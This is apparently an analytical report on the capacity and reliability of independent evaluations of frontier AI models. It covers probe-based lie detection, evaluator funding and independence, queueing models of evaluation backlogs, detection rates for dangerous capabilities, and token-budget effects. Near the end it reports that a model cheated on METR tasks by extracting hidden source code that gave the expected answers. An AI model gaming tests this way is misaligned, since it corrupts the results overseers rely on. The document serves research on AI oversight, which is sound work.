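| Detect whether a developer replaced the model's real response with its response to another input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
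| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to a first hidden layer; data and compute helped modestly |

The first task is a fairness audit. The auditor uses a sample of the model's predictions to estimate the gap between its average scores for two groups, such as a gap of 0.15 when the averages are 0.70 and 0.55. For a simple average, random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so going from 4 queries to 100 reduces it by a factor of five. Examining the model's hidden layers helps less because the gap is a property of its outputs.

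In the second task, the auditor's problem is that the reported response may be false. More responses from the same source provide only weak evidence that any one of them is genuine, and access to the model's internal computation proved decisive. A developer that refuses this access therefore can't fully make up for it by allowing more queries.

Lie detection gave a more mixed result. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, but access to additional layers was not. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lies that had not appeared in training, more access did not always help, but a larger probe still did. Evaluators looking for a new kind of deception face a similar problem, so access to every hidden layer may help them less than they expect.

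The exchange rates cannot yet be used to set the terms of a real evaluation contract. Most of the audited models were small classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the language models were much less capable than the frontier models of 2026. Training and scoring the probes also required correct answers in advance, and a real evaluator would often not have them. In the paper, compute means the size of the probe, so the results do not give the dollar value of a longer agent test. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that better probes might also achieve more with the same resources.

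But the finding that the best mix of resources depends on the question is useful for short evaluations. If evaluators want to know how often a model gives dangerous instructions, a higher usage cap may help more than access to its internals. If they suspect that the model is hiding something, some access to its internals may help more than thousands of extra replies.

### Who pays, and what the payment buys

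The quickest way to expand evaluation capacity is for developers to pay for it themselves. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly because, it says, the work is important and urgent, but it favours pooled or government funding in the long term.

Evaluators paid directly by the company they assess have a reason to please it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They also cite studies of financial auditing which found that such incentives bias auditors' findings towards what management wants. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a policy non-profit that helped draft part of the FRONTIER Act, expects AI evaluators who depend on developers' fees to face the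 same temptation.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each large AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on 2025 spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large listed US companies pay for financial audits. At METR's top advertised salary, $10 million would pay about 20 people, more than three times the number METR is placing at Anthropic. Companies could refuse to contribute if the fund were voluntary, and the supply of researchers would limit how many people it could hire.

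METR does not accept payment from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. But it still depends on the companies for free computing power and permission to study unreleased models, so a developer could take away much of METR's ability to work by withdrawing these.

Developers have also limited what METR could investigate and publish. METR took no payment for its part in the Hugging Face investigation, but Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it described as proprietary, from METR's later report on the company's research. Companies can have good reasons to keep such details from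 their rivals, but readers must then take more of the conclusions on trust. A common fund would not solve this problem unless the evaluators also had rights of access and publication.

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's staff will tell them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, staff who fear for their jobs may be less willing to speak to evaluators, and embedding more evaluators in the company would not change that.

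Rules that protect evaluators' independence can worsen the shortage of qualified people, at least for a time. AI companies employ many of those who know how to test a frontier model, and Koivula and Tlaie warn that recruits from these companies may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing in either direction. This removes a conflict of interest but keeps a qualified person out of the job during that period. Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate between companies, which would require each new team to learn how a different developer works.

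Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to use existing experts better. Small organisations could form consortia or subcontract parts of an audit, so that no group needs specialists in every field. An accreditation programme could certify people by level and speciality. A cybersecurity specialist could then examine how a company protects its models without also being qualified to test them for deception. Auditors could automate procedures where possible, and METR has already released Hawk, its platform for running large evaluations, for others to use.

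Mandatory audits could bring more money and people into the field, but they could also lower the quality of the work. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. To guard against this, Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. It would have to recruit at least some of its experts from the same small pool as the auditors.

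## What happens when models arrive faster than they can be evaluated?

Whether a small team of evaluators can keep up depends on how often new models arrive and how long each evaluation takes. Queueing theory, the mathematical study of waiting lines, relates these two quantities to the resulting delay. It shows that even a team with enough time for its work on average can fall months behind.

### How long a model would wait

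Suppose one team evaluates every new model in order of arrival. Each evaluation takes 20 business days (the service time), and a new model arrives every 25 business days on average, so the arrival rate is 1/25 of a model per business day. Utilisation, the share of the team's time that the work would fill, is the arrival rate times the service time, divided by the number of teams. Here it is 20/25, or 0.8.

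If utilisation is one or more, the backlog grows without limit. Below one, models still have to wait, because some arrive close together and some evaluations overrun. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation for the average wait before a single team starts on a new arrival:

**average wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × S**

- ρ is the utilisation. The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) measures congestion and rises steeply, from 1 at a utilisation of 0.5 to 4 at 0.8 and 19 at 0.95.
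- cₐ² measures how uneven the gaps between arrivals are. It is the variance of the gaps divided by the square of the average gap, so it is zero for a fixed timetable and one when models arrive at random.
- cₛ² measures the unevenness of service times in the same way.
- S is the average service time.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use this formula in *Queue & AI* to study AI-assisted office work. They note that the formula is most accurate near full utilisation, and that it is exact at any utilisation below one if arrivals are random.

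If models in the example arrive at random and evaluation times follow an exponential distribution, with many short evaluations and a few very long ones, both measures of unevenness are one and the average wait is 4 × 1 × 20, or 80 business days. On average, a model would wait 16 weeks for an evaluation that takes four, even though the team is idle for a fifth of the year. If every evaluation took exactly 20 days, the average wait would be 40 days.

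By Little's law, the average number of models waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait, which here is 80/25, or 3.2 models.

A small change in the arrival rate matters a great deal when the team is already busy:

| Average gap between models (business days) | Utilisation | Average wait (business days) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 | 20 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 40 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 22 | 0.91 | 200 |
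| 21 | 0.95 | 400 |

Adding a second team to the original example reduces the average wait from 80 days to about four. Kingman's formula covers only one team, but *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, gives the standard result for several teams that share a queue. The average wait is the chance that a new arrival has to wait, divided by the teams' combined capacity minus the arrival rate. Two teams can finish 0.10 models a day and 0.04 arrive, a difference of 0.06. The chance of having to wait is about 0.23, and dividing that by 0.06 gives 3.8 days.

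The teams get the full benefit only if they share one queue. If each team had its own queue and received half of the models at random, the average wait would be about 13 days, because a model would sometimes wait for one team while the other was free.

### How often models arrive, and what happens when they cluster

The real arrival rate depends on which releases need a full evaluation. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) counts 223 public language models from ten developers between June 2018 and July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 17 days to four within two years. Four calendar days are about 2.9 business days. If every release needed 20 business days of one team's time, the work would fully occupy seven teams, and an eighth would be needed to keep the backlog from growing.

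That estimate is probably too high. The count relies on a third-party release tracker, and OpenAI alone accounts for 63 of the models, so many of them are presumably updates or smaller versions that need less testing. A much stricter definition would include only models that become the most capable in the world. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position on Epoch AI's capabilities index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. With one such model every 35 business days, a single team would have a utilisation of about 0.57. Depending on the definition, the work would therefore fill between about half a team and seven teams for each kind of evaluation, such as biology or hacking.

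Averages also hide the effect of busy months. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026. *July 2026 AI Releases*, a timeline on a data-science website (Sankrityayan, 2026), lists flagship or near-flagship models from four major developers over the next 31 days, and the first models from two newcomers. The pace continued into the autumn, and in November Willison (2026) covered both GLM 5.4, a Chinese model, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on his blog.

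If a team always takes 20 business days to evaluate a model, and six models arrive 25 business days apart, none of them has to wait. If the six instead arrive four business days apart, on 1, 7, 13, 17, 23 and 29 July, the team starts on the first immediately, but the second waits 16 business days, the third 32, and the last 80. The average wait is 40 business days, even though the total work is still 120 days, and the team finishes the last evaluation in mid-December.

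Clustering raises cₐ² in Kingman's formula. If cₐ² were four instead of one in the original example, the average wait would rise from 80 business days to 200. Competition between developers probably does cause such clusters. Because several developers use the same few outside evaluators, each of those evaluators is busy whenever the industry is.

### Why the backlog is usually invisible

In practice, developers rarely let a finished model wait 80 days for an evaluator. They set a release date, and pre-release evaluation ends by then, even if the evaluators haven't finished. This is why Claude Opus 4.6 came out without a formal assessment from Apollo Research.

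The backlog then takes the form of undone work, the evaluation work that evaluators drop because the release date came first. If ten models come out in a year and each gets five of the 20 days it needs, the undone work is 10 × 15, or 150 team-days. (A team-day is one day of one team's work.)

Ten models a year is one every 25 working days, as in the earlier example, but here each model has a fixed release date. The team has about 250 working days a year and needs 200 of them for testing, but it has an unreleased model to test on only 50. Judging by its timesheets, it would seem to have plenty of spare capacity, and it would have no waiting list. The shortage would appear only in a list of the tests that the team wanted to run and didn't, and evaluators seldom publish such lists.

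Clustered releases also add slightly to the undone work. If models arrive at random, some five-day windows overlap and a single team has to split its time between them, which raises the undone work from 150 team-days to about 155. Longer windows overlap more often.

Evaluators can finish some of their work after the release, but its value then depends on how quickly the developer can act on the results. *SARC* has a useful test for a similar problem, in which an AI agent asks a human to approve an action. The test compares the average wait for the human with the time in which someone can still easily reverse the action. If the wait is longer, the human check is too slow to work, even if reviewers have enough capacity to handle all the requests. Its suggested remedies include hiring more reviewers, referring fewer cases to them and blocking the action by default.

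A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, or tighten its safeguards, within days, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Keenable could confirm that 61 of its 223 releases, or 27%, had downloadable weights. If testing finishes after one of these models is released, testers can warn people about a flaw but cannot keep the model out of circulation.

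### Queues in which customers leave

A queue with abandonment, in which customers leave if service takes too long to start, fits this situation better than a queue in which everyone waits. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) describes the standard version, Erlang-A, in which the time each customer is willing to wait is random.

Abandonment keeps the queue from growing without limit even when utilisation, ρ, is above one. The teams can then evaluate only 1/ρ of the models that arrive, and *Fluid Models of Many-server Queues with Abandonment* (2009) gives the share that leaves as (ρ − 1)/ρ. With two teams, 20 days of work per model and a new model every five business days, utilisation is 2, so half of the models leave without an evaluation.

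*A one-dimensional diffusion model for overloaded queues with customer abandonment* (2013) notes that the average wait in such a queue can be about the time it takes to serve one customer, because the customers who leave before being served offset the excess arrivals. A short waiting list is therefore weak evidence that there are enough evaluators.

The Erlang-A queueing model fits pre-release testing only approximately, because its customers leave only before their service begins, whereas an AI model is usually released partway through its evaluation. The fit improves if each planned test counts as a customer, rather than each AI model. A 20-day evaluation could consist of 20 one-day tests, of which five are run and 15 leave the queue on the release date. But those 15 all leave at once, on a date the developer chooses, so the time each test waits before leaving is neither random nor independent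 of the others, as Erlang-A assumes it is.

Erlang-A also assumes that customers who leave never return. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) studies call centres for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, where people who cannot get through affect later demand. Erlang-A recommended up to 84% fewer staff than the paper's own model did for meeting common service targets.

Skipped evaluations can also create work later. A flaw that evaluators had no time to find may require an incident investigation, a repair and new tests, often by people from the same small pool. A planner who assumed that dropped tests create no further work would then hire too few evaluators. The 84% figure cannot be applied to AI because it depends on how often callers try again.

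### What recent models of human review add

Some recent papers apply similar reasoning to people who check AI systems' work. None is specifically about evaluating frontier models, but each adds something the simple queue leaves out.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) considers institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The load on reviewers is the number of submissions, V, times the review time each needs, L. Reviewers can review everything properly only while this load is no more than their available time, C. Beyond that, they can do only a fraction C/(V × L) of the review needed, so they must skip some submissions or spend less time on each. Separating V from L matters for AI models because harder tests can raise L even if V stays the same.

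Naito then shows that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, the load must eventually exceed capacity. If load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling capacity postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years. If load grew as fast as Keenable's count of releases, which roughly doubled each year, doubling capacity would postpone the shortage by only about a year.

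The paper also simulates the problem with assumed ranges for growth. When institutions only add reviewers, 82% of the work exceeds capacity by year ten in the median run. Naito did not estimate the ranges from data, so this figure is not a forecast. The theory applies to places where anyone can submit work at almost no cost, whereas few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Growth in L may therefore be the more lasting problem for AI evaluators.

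The proposed remedy is to limit how much work enters review, measured by countable features such as the number of pages or patent claims. Reviewers then never have to rush, but if demand keeps growing, the share of work they accept for review must fall towards zero. The shortage remains, and the institution has to decide openly whose work will wait. A similar limit for AI models would create a visible queue of unreleased models instead of leaving safety work undone.

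Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, model the backlog period by period for organisations that run AI agents:

**next backlog = max(0, current backlog + new items − review capacity)**

If reviewers can handle 10 items a month and 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two a month and reaches 24 after a year. The backlog cannot fall below zero, so reviewers cannot carry unused hours from a quiet month into a busy one. The paper's condition for stability is that average arrivals must not exceed capacity. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because if arrivals vary and their average equals capacity, the expected backlog still grows without limit.

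In this model, new items depend on both what the agents have done and how much their powers have expanded. If an agent gains access to a payment system, somebody should review that change before the agent spends any money. Similarly, a frontier model may need a new evaluation when its developer gives it new tools, even if the model itself is unchanged. Romanchuk and Bondar present the equation in an appendix as an engineering aid and leave users to estimate its parameters from incidents, near misses, red-teaming and measured review delays.

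For pre-release evaluation, the equation would need one more term to account for unfinished tests, which leave the backlog on the release date.

Bartolucci and Vivo study queues in which AI speeds up the work. A person reviews an AI-written draft, which is usually quicker than doing the task from scratch. Sometimes the reviewer misses an error that later takes a long time to fix. The average wait can therefore rise even as the average time per task falls, because waits also depend on how much the time per task varies.

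In their main example, a task takes a person one hour on average without AI and 0.85 hours with it, including repairs. But occasional long repairs raise cₛ², the variability of task times, from 0.10 to 1.25. When a new task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives an average wait of 0.55 hours without AI and 0.71 hours with it, a 29% increase despite the 15% reduction in work. AI assistance shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, because saving time on each task shortens the wait more when the system is busy. At 0.9 tasks per hour, it cuts the wait from about five hours to three.

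The paper also shows that, because time spent on one draft delays the others, a busy reviewer should examine only drafts whose chance of error exceeds a threshold. That threshold rises with congestion and falls as the cost of a missed error rises. When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in one simulation, the workload increased and the threshold rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Reviewers who minimise total cost therefore check less strictly when more of the work is risky. If an AI developer leaves harm to other people out of the cost of a missed error, its threshold will be higher still.

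### Comparing ways to catch up

The same invented example shows how much different measures would help. It starts with one team, a new model every 25 business days and 20 days of work per model. The third column gives the average wait if models stayed in the queue until the team had finished. The last column gives the work left undone if every model left the queue after five days, assuming no two five-day windows overlap.

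| Change | Utilisation | Average wait (business days) | Undone team-days per ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 80 | 150 |
| A second team shares the queue | 0.40 | 4 | 100 |
| Two organisations, each with one team and its own models, share one queue | 0.80 | 36 | 100 |
| Half of the models are minor updates that need only 5 days | 0.50 | 17 | 75 |
| The team gets an early version 10 days sooner | 0.80 | 80 | 50 |
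| Automation cuts the team's work to 15 days per model | 0.60 | 23 | 100 |

The visible queue and the work left undone are best reduced by different measures. A second team nearly eliminates the wait, but in a five-day window two teams can do only ten team-days of work on a model, and only if they can divide the evaluation neatly. Four teams could in theory finish the whole evaluation in that window, but this would take four times the staff, most of whom would be free between releases. METR has had difficulty hiring, so adding teams is unlikely to solve the problem on its own.

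Organisations can shorten waits without hiring by sharing their existing evaluation teams. If two organisations each have an average wait of 80 days, pooling their models reduces it to about 36 days at the same utilisation. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (2017) reviews the mathematics behind such gains. A common rule of thumb, which *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) traces to a 1981 paper by Halfin and Whitt, is that spare capacity should grow with the square root of the workload. If enough work for one team calls for one spare team, enough work for nine calls for about three, so one large pool needs fewer spare evaluators than several small ones. However, non-disclosure agreements and separate security arrangements can stop a team from moving quickly to another developer's model.

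Triage reserves full evaluations for the models most likely to be dangerous. Charnock and colleagues' access levels do this by giving minor updates lighter testing. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) would also raise the threshold for human review as the backlog grows, so that reviewers respond promptly to the riskiest cases and accept more mistakes on medium-risk ones. In a month like July 2026, an AI evaluator using this approach would require a larger jump in capability before starting a full evaluation.

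It is hard to measure how much more capable one model is than another. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmark results, Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) scores 144.6 and o3 (April 2025) scores 147.1. Their 90% confidence intervals, 142.6 to 147.3 and 145.3 to 148.5, overlap. If a rule required a full evaluation after a gain of two points, measurement error would largely determine whether this difference triggered one. A general index could also miss a large gain in one dangerous skill.

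Developers might also describe a major model as a minor update if this got it through faster. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that a fixed threshold is a weakness when someone is trying to exploit it, and suggest random inspections. Evaluators could fully evaluate a random one in five minor updates. In the example, this would add 15 team-days per ten models and make mislabelling riskier.

Starting tests during training reduces undone work the most, because it lengthens the window from five days to 15. It doesn't lower utilisation, since the team has the same amount of work. It may even add work, because the team has to repeat tests if the model changes before release. If repeats took three days per model, the undone work would be 80 team-days instead of 50. In a patient queue, utilisation would rise to 0.92 and the average wait to about 265 days. Longer windows also overlap more often, so with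 random arrivals and no repeats, a single team would leave about 87 team-days undone instead of 50.

Evaluators can also prepare before the window opens, even without early access. The team in the example has 200 working days a year with no unreleased model to test, and it could use them to build tests and human baselines. Only the work that requires the new model would then have to fit into the five days.

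Automation helps, though its effect depends on how much human time it saves. A team that needs 20 days to evaluate each model but receives a new one every 18 days would fall further behind each month. If automated testing reduced the team's work to 17 days per model, including checking the results and repairing faulty tests, the team would have to use it on more than two-thirds of models to keep up, according to Bartolucci and Vivo's stability condition. An automated test that finishes overnight may save no human time if people then need two weeks to interpret confusing results.

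Extra variability matters less when the team is very busy. In the main example, automation that cuts the work from 20 days to 15 shortens the average wait unless cₛ² rises from one to more than about six. If automation saved only one day, the limit would be about 1.7, and a few evaluations that went badly wrong could cancel the benefit.

Early access and automation can work much better together than separately. A team with 15 days of access to each model and 15 days of work to do on it would finish all its work, as long as its access windows did not overlap. Neither measure achieves that alone.

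### Where the assumptions fail

Releases affect each other, so treating their arrivals as random is a simplification. A developer can bring a release forward because a rival has launched a model, or delay it because of a worrying test result. Bartolucci and Vivo leave this kind of feedback to future work. The queue would partly correct itself if developers postponed releases when evaluators were busy, but not if they released sooner to avoid a long wait.

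The formulas for shared queues also treat all teams as interchangeable. A biosecurity team cannot take over a hacking evaluation, so an organisation with one team of each kind has two separate queues. Sometimes a single expert is the bottleneck. If one specialist spends ten days on every model and a model arrives every 11 days, the specialist is busy 91% of the time, and hiring more people for other parts of the evaluation will not shorten the wait for that specialist.

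Service times are unlikely to stay the same either. Evaluators under pressure can work faster by checking less. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* describes a similar choice for doctors, who can quickly confirm an AI's diagnosis or make their own. Harder tests, on the other hand, make thorough evaluations take longer. If the work in the main example grew from 20 days to 24 with no change in the arrival rate, utilisation would reach 0.96 and the average wait would be 576 business days.

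The average waits assume a queue that has run under constant conditions long enough to settle. With ten models a year and a utilisation of 0.8, the settling time, as usually defined, is about 1,800 business days, or seven years. Frontier AI will have changed a great deal by then, so the formulas are better for comparing measures than for predicting how long a particular model will wait.

Nobody appears to have published a queueing model fitted to data on frontier-model evaluations. The published windows show how long some evaluators had, but not how long they needed. To estimate the terms in these formulas, researchers would need each model's dates of first access and release, the staff time each evaluation used, the tests evaluators planned but dropped, the problems that came back after release, and the amount of work those problems took. Developers and evaluators could record most of this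 without revealing anything about how a model works.

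## What does a shortened evaluation miss?

When a release date cuts an evaluation short, evaluators can count the tests they dropped but not the flaws those tests would have found. To estimate the missed flaws, they need to know how the chance of finding one depends on the amount of testing. A mathematical theory describes this relationship, but few measurements show what happens when evaluators get more days. Most show what happens when an AI model gets more attempts at a test.

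### How dangers escape detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity, y. Each test can show that a model has reached a particular point on the scale. Nobody observes the model's true level, yₜ, so evaluators estimate it as ŷ, the highest level at which any test detected something. The theory assumes that tests for levels above yₜ always come back negative, so ŷ can be lower than yₜ but not higher.

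Tests can also miss dangers that are present. The test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate of detection per unit of the scale around level y, so the chance of a detection within a narrow band of width Δ is about r(y) × Δ. The estimate ends up at or below some level ŷ only if the tests miss the danger in every band between ŷ and yₜ. Multiplying the chances of all these misses, and letting the bands become ever narrower, gives the probability of that outcome:

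**F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), where the integral runs from ŷ to yₜ**

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model above a certain threshold on this scale. If sensitivity is constant, the integral is the sensitivity times the model's distance past the threshold. With a sensitivity of 2 and a model 0.5 past the threshold, the chance of a miss is exp(−1), or 37%. Halving the sensitivity raises this to exp(−0.5), or 61%.

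| Distance past the threshold | Chance of a miss, sensitivity 2 | Sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 78% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| 1 | 14% | 37% | 61% |
| 2 | 2% | 14% | 37% |

The units of the scale are arbitrary, so the table shows only how the chances change. If sensitivity rose in proportion to testing time and reached 2 after 20 business days, it would be 0.5 after five days, the median window in the published cases. Evaluators would then miss 78% of models half a unit past the threshold. The true figure could be higher if evaluators spend the first few days preparing, or lower if they run their best tests first.

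In one of the two testing failures that Bova and colleagues describe, evaluators underestimate how dangerous models are. If the tests' sensitivity stays constant, the average underestimate levels off at one divided by the sensitivity, which is half a unit at a sensitivity of 2 and a whole unit at 1. But if nobody has built good tests for the more severe dangers, the underestimate keeps growing as models improve.

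The other failure is that evaluators notice too late that models have crossed a threshold. In the paper's example, danger is measured on a scale that runs to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per period. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. When the tests detect the crossing, the average delay is 0.5 periods with the better set and 1.5 with the weaker one. The chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 10% even with the weaker set, because it covers every level equally well.

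That changes when Bova and colleagues reduce the sensitivity of both sets of tests to 0.1 above level 6, as if evaluators had run out of resources to build harder ones. The weaker set's chance of never detecting the threshold crossing rises to 40%, while the better set's stays around 10%. If the threshold is well above level 6, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

If evaluators put every resource into tests for severe dangers, they would have little warning that models were approaching the threshold, and a developer might have no safeguards ready when one crossed it. The paper therefore recommends dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. Postponing tests makes them harder to build, because evaluators have less time and know less about how quickly the danger is rising.

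The paper also simulates a race in which competition reduces spending on new tests. Early estimates are accurate because the first tests were ahead of the models. Soon after models overtake those tests, the estimates become much worse. A developer whose evaluations have been reliable for several years may therefore have little warning before they become unreliable.

Another assumption is that when one test misses a danger, the next is no more likely to miss it. In practice, one mistake in the test set-up can make every test miss the danger. If there is a one-in-five chance of such a mistake, the 37% chance of a miss becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.37, or about 50%, and no number of additional tests on the same set-up can bring it below 20%. Evaluators would do better to spend some of their extra time debugging the set-up.

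Nobody has yet measured r(y) for a real evaluation. Bova and colleagues considered two published examples, Apollo Research's tests for scheming (deceptively pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's) and METR's tests of an o1 model on software and research tasks. They concluded that they could not convert the reported success rates into sensitivities. Real tests also produce false alarms, and the chance of a miss at a given level can change as models become more capable.

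### What testers have found late

In the best-known case of a late finding, GPT-4's testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly. Windows Central gives a similar account. Two months is about 40 business days, twice the EU Code's example of 20 and eight times the median published window. If the testers had stopped after 20 business days, they would presumably have missed these capabilities.

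This is only one case, and it comes from an anonymous source. Neither account names the capabilities or explains why the testers took two months to find them. The testers may have needed that long to learn how to question an unfamiliar system, and testers of later models could have used the same methods from the first day. If so, a long evaluation of one model would allow shorter evaluations of similar ones, but it would help less in finding a new kind of capability.

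Evaluators have also warned that their results may understate what a model can do. METR tested OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple agent software, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected o3 to score higher with more effort on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. METR did not mean that it had less time to test o3 than o1, according to a correction reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*.

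In METR's earlier tests, o1-preview and o1-mini did no better than the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. A developer could cite the comparison as evidence of safety, even though a release decision based on a capability threshold depends on the upper limit.

### How results change with more computing

Researchers can measure one part of this problem directly by giving a model the same task with a larger budget. The budget is usually a limit on the total tokens the model reads and writes. If the model solves the task only with the larger budget, an evaluation with the smaller one would have missed that ability.

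The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, tested models on private cybersecurity tasks with different token budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

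The article gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. The first doubling takes 2 million more tokens and the last takes about 25 million more, for the same gain.

Even the large budgets were affordable. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550. This is far less than evaluators' salaries, though longer tasks or many more repeats would cost more.

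A broader study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the benefit depends on the kind of task. The researchers tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted each task five times while being told whether its answers were correct and five times without being told. The models could submit many answers within one attempt, and software summarised their earlier work when it became too long for them to process.

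| Benchmark | Subject | Highest typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work in a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
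| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains have different explanations. For the two software benchmarks, typical budgets were already more than half the size of the larger ones, so there was little room to improve. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, scores on these two benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The gains on the first two benchmarks also varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

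More computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. A model can often check a hacking attempt too, because a break-in usually either works or fails. McFadyen and colleagues found a related effect on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers raised success by 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points when they did not. A short evaluation may therefore understate hacking ability more than it understates skills for which feedback is slow or unclear.

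The estimated length of the tasks a model can complete also depends on the token budget. AISI uses an 80% time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

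Newer models also benefit more from a higher token limit. For models released over about a year, the trend in AISI's estimated horizons was around 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Evaluators who kept the same token limit for each new generation would therefore miss a growing share of what models could do.

Some evaluators deliberately set a low token limit. AISI capped some of its tests at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate their time horizons. The capped results understate what the models can do. A regulator could still reasonably use them to compare progress between models, but a developer deciding whether a model had crossed a danger threshold would need to know how it performed without the cap.

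### Where more testing adds little

Other studies found much smaller gains. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a substantially larger token budget barely improved one model's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, even though the model had reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed. The model may simply have been unable to solve those tasks.

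*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared attack and defence. Success on Cybench rose unevenly with spending. On a benchmark of defensive work, where models investigate security incidents, spending more and using software tools more did not meaningfully improve results. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest and cost less than some of its competitors.

Researchers also disagree about where the gains stop. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance levelled off in every release period it examined. AISI saw no levelling off in simulated network attacks, where raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. It later found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. The difference may come from the tasks,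 because a long attack gives a model more useful work to do than a short question does.

If a model's score never levels off, evaluators have no natural point to stop and report it. METR (2026) describes the alternative of choosing a score and reporting how much spending the model needs to reach it. Irregular's version is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a hacking task costs $10 per attempt and the model succeeds 30% of the time, each success costs about $33. Evaluators can then ask whether an attacker would pay that much, which is closer to what a release decision requires than a score measured at an arbitrary spending limit.

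Sometimes the tests themselves are the problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
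|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

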